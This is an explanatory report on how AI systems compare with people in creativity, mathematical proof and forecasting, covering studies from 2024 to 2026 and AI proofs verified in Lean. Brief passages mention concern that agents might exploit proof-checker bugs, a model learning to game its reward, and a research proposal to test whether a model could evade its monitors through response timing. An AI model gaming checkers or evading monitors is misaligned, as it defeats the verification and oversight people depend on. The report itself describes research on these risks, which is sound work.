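The comparison with top scorers also favours people. The researchers selected the top tenth using the same answers they then compared with the models, so some of those people were probably lucky. For each model, they averaged all 500 answers, including the unlucky ones. People's DAT scores are fairly stable from one attempt to the next, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but retesting the same people would probably narrow it.

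Researchers disagree even about average scores. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* compared about 10,000 human answers with almost 200,000 from models and found that the models were no more creative than people on average, and that people were again ahead among the top scores. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026), 26,585 people scored higher on average than the people in Schapiro's comparison.

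| Who or what took the DAT | Average score |
|---|---|
| A short program that picks distant words | 94.1 |
| GPT-4 (2023), highest temperature | 85.6 |
| Language models, Schapiro and colleagues | 81.1 |
| People, Zhuo and colleagues | 80.9 |
| People, Schapiro and colleagues | 78.4 |

The two groups of people differ by 2.5 points, almost as much as the people and models do in Schapiro's comparison. Whether AI beats the average person on this test therefore depends a good deal on which people take it.

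Building even bigger models seems unlikely to improve their creativity much. Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from early 2026. Larger models did better, but the gains shrank with size. The curve the researchers fitted stops rising at roughly 100 billion parameters, though they had to estimate the sizes of the closed models. The same pattern appeared when the models wrote film plots.

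*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared 201 people with 80 models from 2024 to 2026 on a wider range of tasks: unusual uses, scientific questions, design problems, metaphors and short stories. A computer scored the answers for novelty and variety. On a scale where 0 is average, the best person scored 0.65 and the best model, Kimi K2 from September 2025, scored 0.53. The study included more people than models, so a person was more likely to score highest by chance. People made up about the same share of the top 30 as of the whole group, which suggests rough equality near the top.

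The ranking of models also depended heavily on the tasks. A small Mistral model came third among the models on these five tasks but 69th on the full benchmark of 67 sets of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, all from 2026, did best on the full benchmark. Even so, a model that did well in one creative field usually did well in the others. People's creativity is more specialised, and someone who writes good poetry may have no talent for engineering.

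### Poems and stories without the author's name

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published the best-known blind test of poetry in 2024. They showed 1,634 people poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath, along with imitations by ChatGPT, using the 2022 model GPT-3.5. People correctly judged whether a poet or AI had written a poem 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, 696 people generally rated the AI poems higher than the poets' own, but they rated any poem lower when told that AI had written it. Few of the participants read much poetry. The AI poems were easier to understand, and readers may have mistaken the difficulty of the poets' work for AI incoherence.

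Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University and her colleagues reported a similar result for fiction in August 2026. Their study involved 1,682 readers and six stories, three by human authors and three that AI had generated from them, according to the Chinese newspaper 新京报 in *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026). dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that readers couldn't tell which were which. They found the AI stories more engaging, but CNN Indonesia's *Studi* (2026) adds that they valued a story more if they thought a person had written it.

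Three pairs of stories are a small sample. The AI versions also started from finished human stories, with the characters and plot already invented, so the experiment tested how well AI could tell a story more than how well it could invent one.

These two studies support the claim that judges prefer human work only when they know who made it. Expert readers are the main exception. In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked creative writing graduate students and several AI models, mostly from 2024, to write short passages in the style of award-winning authors. Other readers with the same training, who didn't know the source, strongly preferred the students' passages, while ordinary readers were divided. But when the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, both groups preferred its passages. The experts' preference for the students' writing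 was therefore real, but it depended on the model's training.

AI judges are a poor substitute for either group. Beaty and colleagues re-examined 718 very short stories from an earlier study. Human judges had given the stories by people an average of 2.93 out of 5 and those by GPT-4 an average of 2.94. An AI judge had given the stories by people 3.09 and those by GPT-4 3.92. Many creativity benchmarks use AI judges, so they may overstate how well models write.

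The evidence on current models is thinner. The business professor Ethan Mollick tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a video the model made from a single request as creative, playful and about as good as a human expert could make with code alone. Mollick also asked for an enjoyable website based on a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself. This is one user's experience, and he wondered whether his instructions were partly to blame. Still, tests that use short stories or lists of words can't reveal this kind of weakness, because judges see only the finished text and never ask for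 another draft.

### Research ideas before and after the work

Research ideas offer a better test of usefulness because someone can carry them out. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked 49 researchers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to propose projects on language models. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the model wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, and a program removed the duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Experts judged the AI proposals more novel than the human ones, without knowing which were which.

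For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea. Of these ideas, 19 came from humans and 24 from AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and could change details of the experiments but not the main method. Then 58 experts reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

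| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The finding that the AI ideas lost their early lead is reliable. They ended up below the human ideas, but with so few projects this final difference could be due to chance.

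Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work, so sounding impressive gives it an advantage that it loses once the project is finished and reviewers can see the results. The AI ideas' novelty scores even fell by a point, although the main method stayed the same, so the first reviewers had probably overrated them. Studies that stop at the proposal may therefore make AI look better than it is, and a DAT score is even weaker evidence of whether an idea will be useful.

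Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, and AI systems have since proved famous open conjectures. The result is therefore more useful as a guide to testing ideas than as evidence of what current models can do. Repeating the experiment at the same scale would take about 4,400 hours of expert work.

### Better stories that are more alike

Si and colleagues also found little variety among the AI ideas. Only about 200 of the 4,000 on each topic were distinct. A collection can contain excellent ideas and still have little variety, so quality and variety need to be measured separately.

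In a 2024 study, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and others up to five. Another 600 people rated the results. Stories by writers who could get five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than those by writers working alone, and the least creative writers benefited most. But the stories by writers with access to AI were more similar to one another. Each writer had a good reason to use AI, even though a collection of such stories would be less varied.

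Liwei Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), reported that models often repeated themselves on a large collection of open-ended questions, and that models from different companies gave similar answers. In one test, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that nearly all the answers compared time to a river or a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed the metaphors and found more than two groups. They also objected to using the similarity between answers to unrelated questions as the baseline. Any two metaphors about time will seem alike next to a recipe for soup, because both are about time. A stricter comparison removed much, but not all, of the effect. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

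It is easier to show that a single model repeats itself. GPT-5.4 had the highest DAT score in Schapiro's comparison, yet it used "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used "justice" in all 40 of its answers. The most common word among Bellemare-Pepin's 100,000 people was "car", which appeared in 1.4% of answers. Schapiro and colleagues also found that a model's DAT score didn't predict how much its answers to open questions varied.

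Comparing 40 answers from one model with answers from 40 people isn't entirely fair. The people have different memories and interests, while each conversation with the model starts from the same parameters. One person who forgot each answer before giving the next might also repeat words. The difference still matters in practice, because hundreds of millions of people ask the same few models their questions.

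Models may also be growing more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the Alternative Uses Task, the average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40, on a scale where 0 means the same meaning. On everyday open-ended questions, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. They treated each list of uses as one answer and did not adjust for length. If newer models write longer lists, the lists could look more alike simply because each covers more of the common uses.

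### Where the sameness comes from

Much of the repetition comes from the training after pretraining, when companies teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. Schapiro and colleagues compared five models before and after this stage. The average DAT score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, but the number of different words in 40 answers fell from 296 to 97.

Jiayi Zhang and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2025. People who rate answers tend to prefer familiar ones, even among answers of equal quality. In the researchers' analysis, training on such ratings raises the original probability of each equally good answer to a power greater than one, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. This favors the answers that were already most likely. Suppose a model has three equally good metaphors for time, and uses a river in 50% of its answers, a thief in 30% and a weaver in 20%.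 With a power of four, these become 87%, 11% and 2%.

This can also explain some of the similarity between different companies' models, because the companies' raters probably have similar tastes. The models also learn from much of the same text, and some learn from one another's answers. Neither cause is unavoidable in neural networks, although a company would have to give up some of what its raters like to remove the influence of their tastes.

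Users can recover some of the variety through prompting. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers at once, with a probability for each, variety in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Beaty and colleagues told 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective", and the models' scores for novelty and variety rose about four times as much as when ten models reasoned before answering. A higher temperature made GPT-4 repeat itself less, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept using the word "justice" even at a very high setting. But in *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, models scored lower on the DAT when researchers told them to answer as Leonardo da Vinci or Marie Curie, and repeated requests for more creativity led them to give fake answers.

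Developers can change the model itself. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) adjusts parameters to increase divergent thinking and reduce repetition. In Chakrabarty's experiment, further training gave ChatGPT a different style for each author.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that prompting and similar adjustments were not enough and that developers would have to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute this, because prompting reliably increased variety in their tests. But Patel and colleagues cite research in which prompting alone didn't prevent sameness. Both findings can be true, because a prompt can make a model's answers more varied but still less varied than answers from a group of people.

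## Open problems in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics test novelty and usefulness together, without the need for subjective ratings. A proof is either valid or not, and the solution to a problem that has been open for decades is unlikely to be in a model's training data. Not long ago, people were clearly ahead of AI on these problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how mathematicians tried an AI system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025. The system slightly improved on the best known answer for 23 and equalled it for 36.

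### From small improvements to the Riemann hypothesis

AI systems got much better at solving open mathematical problems during 2026. In May, George Tsoukalas and colleagues presented an agent that had solved nine open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026). In July, The Algorithmic Bridge reported that OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol took an hour to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks. The same month, Anthropic's Fable disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* covered OpenAI's later proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, the standard description of how fluids move, can break down. This was the first time AI had solved one of the seven Millennium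 Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward.

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 open problems. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the results are complete solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Almost all the results came from a single agent with a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

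Two of the October results are methods for very common calculations. The Fourier transform separates a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies, and since the 1960s the best method had taken about n log n steps for n measurements. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gives the new running time in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), both for this and for multiplying two n-digit numbers, as roughly

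n × (log n)^0.9999999999999

For a billion measurements, this is smaller than n log n by about one part in three trillion. The improvement has no practical value, but it proved that n log n was not the limit. Seven weeks later, OpenAI found the limit for the Fourier transform. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that about n × √(log n) simple operations are enough, and that no method built from such operations can use fewer. For a billion measurements, this reduces the factor multiplying n from 30 to about 5.5, ignoring constants. According to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026), the result has a machine-checked proof.

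The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number k is prime with probability 1/ln k. Adding up these probabilities gives an estimate, E(n), of π(n), the number of primes up to n. The hypothesis limits the error in this estimate:

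|π(n) − E(n)| < C × √n × ln n

where C is a constant. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate is wrong by only about 38,000, well below √n, which is a million. Before October, nobody had been able to rule out errors that grow almost as fast as n itself. One of OpenAI's results, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, reduced the limit to about n^(7/8).

Another version of the hypothesis says that the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, an infinite set of numbers, all lie on one line. In August, Anthropic had also announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the share of these zeros proved to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that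 he had guided the model through months of work. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

### How a computer checks a proof

Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, instead of an ordinary paper. A Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even has to spell out that if a = 2m and b = 2k, then a + b = 2(m + k). A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms or theorems it has already accepted, and rejects the proof if a step is missing. This check doesn't depend on who wrote the code or whether anyone understands it.

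Lean's developers and users checked Alpöge's proof within a day, as *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes. Experts had already vetted Lean's standard statement of the hypothesis, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement, not an easier one with altered definitions. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Lean's own kernel and several independent ones then accepted the proof.

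The independent kernels were a precaution against bugs, which have allowed proofs that 0 = 1 in the past. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during the year, and that some people worried an agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. He has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. He had finished his own checker, con-leche, shortly before. It comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and it accepted Alpöge's proof too.

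However, Lean checks only the code. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof OpenAI released for Navier-Stokes did not match the written one. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, and within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired fourteen. Aaronson noted in November that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean proof.

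Human proofs need checking as well. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its posting, several people had reported problems that AI models had helped them find.

### Why reliable checking makes so much difference

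Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a valid proof each time it tries. In 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. But somebody then has to pick out the valid proofs. A reviewer who accepts one bad proof in twenty will pass about fifteen bad ones along with three good ones. A proof checker passes only the good ones, and takes a little computer time instead of weeks of an expert's attention.

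Developers can train a model with the same signal. Reinforcement learning depends on a reliable reward, as Cursor found when its model learned to make invalid requests. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, learned by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements in Lean. Each success that Lean confirmed strengthened the model. For the hardest contest problems, it kept training on easier variations of each one until it could solve the original.

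AlphaGo Zero learned Go in much the same way, since the rules always determine the winner. Neither method is sample-efficient, but both work because another attempt takes little effort and needs no new data from people. Most research has no such quick test. Si and colleagues, for example, needed weeks of a researcher's time to test each idea. Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how soon AI will do as well in fields where nobody can check an answer easily.

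### A proof on the third day

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is a good case for seeing what people and AI each contributed, because experts have already studied the proof. The conjecture came from a question about quantum computers. A quantum computer can factor large numbers far faster than any known method for ordinary computers, because the problem contains a hidden repeating pattern. Random strings of bits almost never have such a pattern. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether a quantum computer could still answer yes-or-no questions about most random strings after reading exponentially fewer bits than an ordinary computer would need.

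Earlier work had turned this into a question about polynomials. If a quantum computer reads the string T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, in which no term multiplies more than 2T of them together. An ordinary computer can imitate it by estimating the polynomial's value from a few bits. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example:

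f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Each x is 0 or 1. The influence of a bit is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. It is 0.5², or 0.25, for x₄ and 0.01 for x₃. For x₁ and x₂ it is 0.02 each, because flipping either matters only when the other is 1. An ordinary computer should therefore read x₄ first, which reduces the standard deviation of f from 0.27 to 0.10.

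The computer can then keep reading the most influential remaining bit until f hardly varies. On average, reading a bit lowers the total influence of all the bits by at least that bit's influence. The total can't exceed the degree, d, which is the largest number of bits in one term. So the method finishes quickly if there is always a bit with enough influence.

*Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (Aaronson, 2026) dates the conjecture to 2009. The conjecture is that as long as f varies substantially, some bit has an influence of at least one divided by a fixed power of d, however many bits there are. The proof gives about 1/d⁶, according to *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026). An ordinary computer then needs to read at most about d⁷ bits (d × d⁶), which may be a lot but isn't exponential.

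Specialists had worked on the problem for years and proved special cases. In 2019, Aaronson wrote about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong. In August 2026, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan settled the question for quantum algorithms that read the string in a fixed number of parallel rounds.

The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) then used its own research system, which ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model, to work on the full conjecture. The system produced a complete proof on the third day, and Lean verified it. It later improved the result twice while working on related problems. Aaronson doesn't know how much the model contributed and how much PSI's software did.

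The proof uses ideas from Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang, who had made progress on the conjecture, and from David Reimer, who had proved a theorem in probability that limits how often two events happen for separate reasons. Blanc and his three co-authors studied the proof and told PSI that it extends several lines of earlier work and combines them "in a rather magical way". They have since written an explanation for other experts. Aaronson thinks people would very probably have found a proof themselves, given some more years.

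### New ideas and old ones

Experts reached a similar verdict on AI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to require new concepts, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that it needed only unnoticed connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, who had developed some of the techniques with Maksym Radziwiłł, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

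The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another of the October results, contains a newer idea. The conjecture is that even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of a large system of simple equations, no efficient method can always find values that satisfy just 1% (assuming, as nearly everyone does, that P ≠ NP). Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked on it since about 2009. Earlier attempts got stuck on the limitations of two known codes (ways of representing information with built-in redundancy), and OpenAI's model invented a third. On the first evening Moshkovitz called the new code "some alien craziness". After studying it with colleagues for several weeks, she could describe it as a known code with an added noise test, and she considers it the proof's main innovation.

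AI has also found things that mathematicians had stopped looking for. In one case reported by Quanta Magazine, it constructed an object that an influential 1996 paper had said couldn't exist. When AI constructs individual objects like this, it seems to do more than rearrange what people have already written, although these examples fall well short of a new theory.

Machine proofs may also resemble one another more than they resemble people's. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by which earlier results each proof used. Proofs from different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs. If that holds for harder mathematics, people may still find approaches that the models miss.

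### Thinking time and training

Each October result took surprisingly little computation. Leech and colleagues put it very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. The earlier partial result, from August, took more, at 31 million output tokens (*Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens*, 2026).

Twenty million tokens are about 15 million words. A person thinking aloud at 150 words a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 210 working days to say that much, and about ten to say a million tokens. OpenAI's model failed on about ten problems for each one it solved. If the failures used as many tokens as the successes, each result took the equivalent of half a year to nine years of such thinking. Andrew Wiles spent seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, so the amount of searching may be comparable to a human mathematician's.

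A mathematics student who read full-time for ten years would get through only about a hundred-thousandth of the text that a large model trains on. But a trained model can use what it has learned in every field at once. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that Alpöge's proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, which is more than almost anyone could master. Mathematicians still learn from far less material, but this no longer makes them better at finding proofs.

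### Understanding the results

The work mathematicians do besides proving theorems now matters more. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that AI is speeding up finding and checking proofs much more than explaining them. In a November post on three new results (Tao, 2026), he ranked the proofs by how well people had digested them and put Alpöge's last.

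The length of that proof is part of the difficulty. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version ran to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge admitted an earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) offers a 265-page guide for human readers, but it relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

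The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that such a result isn't a proof at all, because a proof has to be intelligible to people and give them insight. This is a fair account of what mathematicians want from a proof, but even an unreadable one matters, because number theorists have published many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of these are now established.

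Tao (2026) raised a more practical worry in September, before OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result. He wrote that the answer would make little difference to weather forecasting, since engineers already know how well their simulations work. He valued the problem mainly as a source of further advances in mathematics, and feared that an AI solution could spoil it for that purpose. The Association for Human Mathematics went further and condemned OpenAI's October release, complaining that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson rejects this position. He thinks anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, and that the group gave no reason why holding back would serve the public. But he wants human understanding to remain at the centre of the field, partly because people who understand the new ideas could apply them elsewhere.

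In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes encouraging new and compelling explanations of why a proof works by giving them the kind of academic credit that new proofs have traditionally earned.

But AI is already helping with explanations too. Moshkovitz found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI help, and GPT-6 Astra gave her a clear statement of one step by combining claims scattered throughout the text. Rubinstein wrote his guide with three AI systems. Tao calls AI's record at explaining proofs mixed and expects it to improve considerably. He also warns that a very polished text can be easy to read but hard to learn from, because readers come to understand the difficult parts by working through them. Mathematicians who want to understand a proof will have to do that work themselves, even if AI becomes better than people at explaining it.

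### Posing problems and building theories

People posed the famous problems that AI solved in 2026 and usually chose which ones to give it. In smaller projects, they also supply the idea. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ends with a statement that the author had the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the author improved it. Moshkovitz can imagine a "heavenly" future for mathematicians with vision and creative ideas, because AI could check those ideas and carry them out.

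Computers can easily produce questions. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti generated conjectures about networks, and the mathematician Fan Chung proved one of them in 1988. Current models also help extend results. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lowered OpenAI's limit of 7/8 within weeks, and its acknowledgments credit an OpenAI model with helping to search for better bounds. AI systems have also ranked open problems by importance, and the October results include 90 of their top 500. Whether they judge what is worth studying as well as an expert does is a separate question, which also arises in other sciences.

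Theories are the hardest part to assess. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that proving theorems was never the main purpose of mathematics. Its example is the general equation of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that no formula of the usual kind can solve it, and few people now remember his argument. Évariste Galois explained which equations have such a formula, and his way of thinking transformed algebra. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) makes a similar point about Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. Before Turing could prove anything, he had to notice that a clerk mechanically following rules could be treated as a mathematical object.

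These arguments come from history rather than from tests of AI. The new code in the Unique Games proof shows that a model can invent a definition when a particular proof needs one, but Galois and Turing changed which questions other people asked. Nobody could have recognised an achievement of that kind in the few months since AI began to solve famous problems. Galois's main work, for example, didn't appear in print until 1846, 14 years after his death.

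## Intuitive judgement: forecasting and choosing research

Experts often know what to do before they can explain why. A fire officer may order a crew out of a house moments before the floor gives way, and a mathematician may sense that an odd problem is worth a year's work. Psychologists mostly explain this kind of intuition as recognition that people build up from experience. Machines also learn from experience, so they may develop intuition too, although many people expect it to remain a human strength because nobody can write down the rules for it.

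### When intuition deserves trust

The classic evidence comes from chess. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master put back about 16 pieces correctly, and a beginner about four. When the researchers placed the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared. He had seen so many games that he recognised common groups of pieces at a glance, but his memory was no better in general. Simon later wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

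Recognition can also go wrong, and Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) tries to identify when to rely on it. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other experts whose snap decisions were often right. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions. The environment has to be regular, so that signs an expert can notice reliably go with particular outcomes, and the expert needs long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those signs.

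A regular environment can still involve luck. Poker does, but its odds are stable, and a player who keeps overrating a certain kind of hand will lose money on it. Kahneman and Klein thought the price of a single share and the politics of the distant future were too irregular for anyone to develop real intuitions about.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true. He must have felt as sure as a chess master, which is why Kahneman and Klein warned against treating an expert's confidence as evidence that the expert is right. According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise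 in decisions develops only under particular conditions.

If this account is right, a machine should be able to learn the same patterns wherever feedback is plentiful, and it can practise far more than a person. AlphaGo Zero learned to recognise promising moves from 4.9 million games. People should keep their lead longer where outcomes are clear but rare, because they need fewer examples than machines do. Where nobody ever finds out who was right, there is little reason to trust a machine's intuition and not much more reason to trust an expert's.

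### How to score a forecast

Carefully worded forecasting questions have clear outcomes. A person who answers fifty questions every three months learns only two hundred outcomes a year, some of them long after making the forecast. A developer can train a model on thousands of old questions, as long as the model hasn't already read the answers.

One outcome can't show whether a forecast of 70% was right, so forecasters need scores over many questions. Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, uses a logarithmic rule. To compare two forecasters on a yes-or-no question, it takes the probabilities they gave to what actually happened, p and q. The first forecaster's score against the second is

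100 × ln(p ÷ q)

Suppose Ana gives a ceasefire a probability of 80% and Ben gives it 60%. If the ceasefire happens, Ana scores 100 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.6), or 29 points. If it doesn't, she loses 69 points, because she gave that outcome 20% and Ben gave it 40%. If such ceasefires happen 80% of the time, she gains about 9 points per question on average. If they happen 60% of the time, she loses about 10.

The rule also rewards honesty. Someone who believes that an event has probability b, but reports r, expects a score that rises and falls with

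b × ln r + (1 − b) × ln(1 − r)

The slope of this expression is b/r − (1 − b)/(1 − r), which is zero when r equals b. Exaggerating in either direction therefore lowers the expected score.

### Professionals against bots

Since 2024, Metaculus has compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, programs that forecast without human help.

| Period of the questions | Bots' average score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
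|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| May to August 2026 | −0.26 | – |

The last result, from Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, is a statistical tie. A gap of 20 points means that when the bots gave the eventual outcome a 49% chance, the professionals typically gave it 60%, while a gap of 0.26 points is the difference between 59.8% and 60%.

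Despite the tie, either team could be eight or nine points better than the other if the summer comparison was about as precise as the one in spring 2025. Still, the professionals' lead in 2025 was far too large to be luck, and it had almost disappeared by spring 2026.

Better search tools probably don't explain much of the change. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes eleven bots that all used the language model DeepSeek-R1 but searched for information in different ways. The differences between their scores were small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 is an older model, though, and a stronger one might make better use of a good search tool.

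AI has also won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition open to people and machines. Each season has about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026. No AI had won before. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in the previous Cup, people came first and second and a system from the start-up Preseen came third. With only about fifty questions, luck can affect the rankings considerably, and the more AI systems enter, the more likely it is that one of them gets lucky.

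Not every AI system does this well. *AI forecasting in 2026* follows the bots that Metaculus runs itself. In the spring 2026 Cup, a bot that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions, slightly worse than was typical for that group. It also ranked 33rd in the full field of 1,130, but that rank is less impressive than it looks because most entrants answered only some of the questions.

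Forecasters can also do well without much judgement if they can see a market price. ForecastBench, another comparison of people and AI, shows forecasters the market price on some questions. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters (84%) scored worse than they would have by copying the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it.

Professional forecasters and bots both look up facts and past frequencies, then use intuition to decide which facts matter and how far to depart from the usual frequency. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best bots now do this about as well as professionals. Forecasts about the distant future are harder to compare because nobody can score them yet.

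### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

Researchers get much worse feedback on their choice of projects. A project takes months and can fail for reasons unrelated to the idea. Researchers also never learn how the projects they rejected would have turned out.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models choose the same projects as AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 short proposals for 45 research questions. One proposal was to measure whether a model could use clues such as response times to evade its monitors. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (an idea at the level of an experienced full-time researcher). Each proposal had four scorers, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

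The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, each pair labelled with the one a researcher preferred. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. The other models scored between 41% and 59%.

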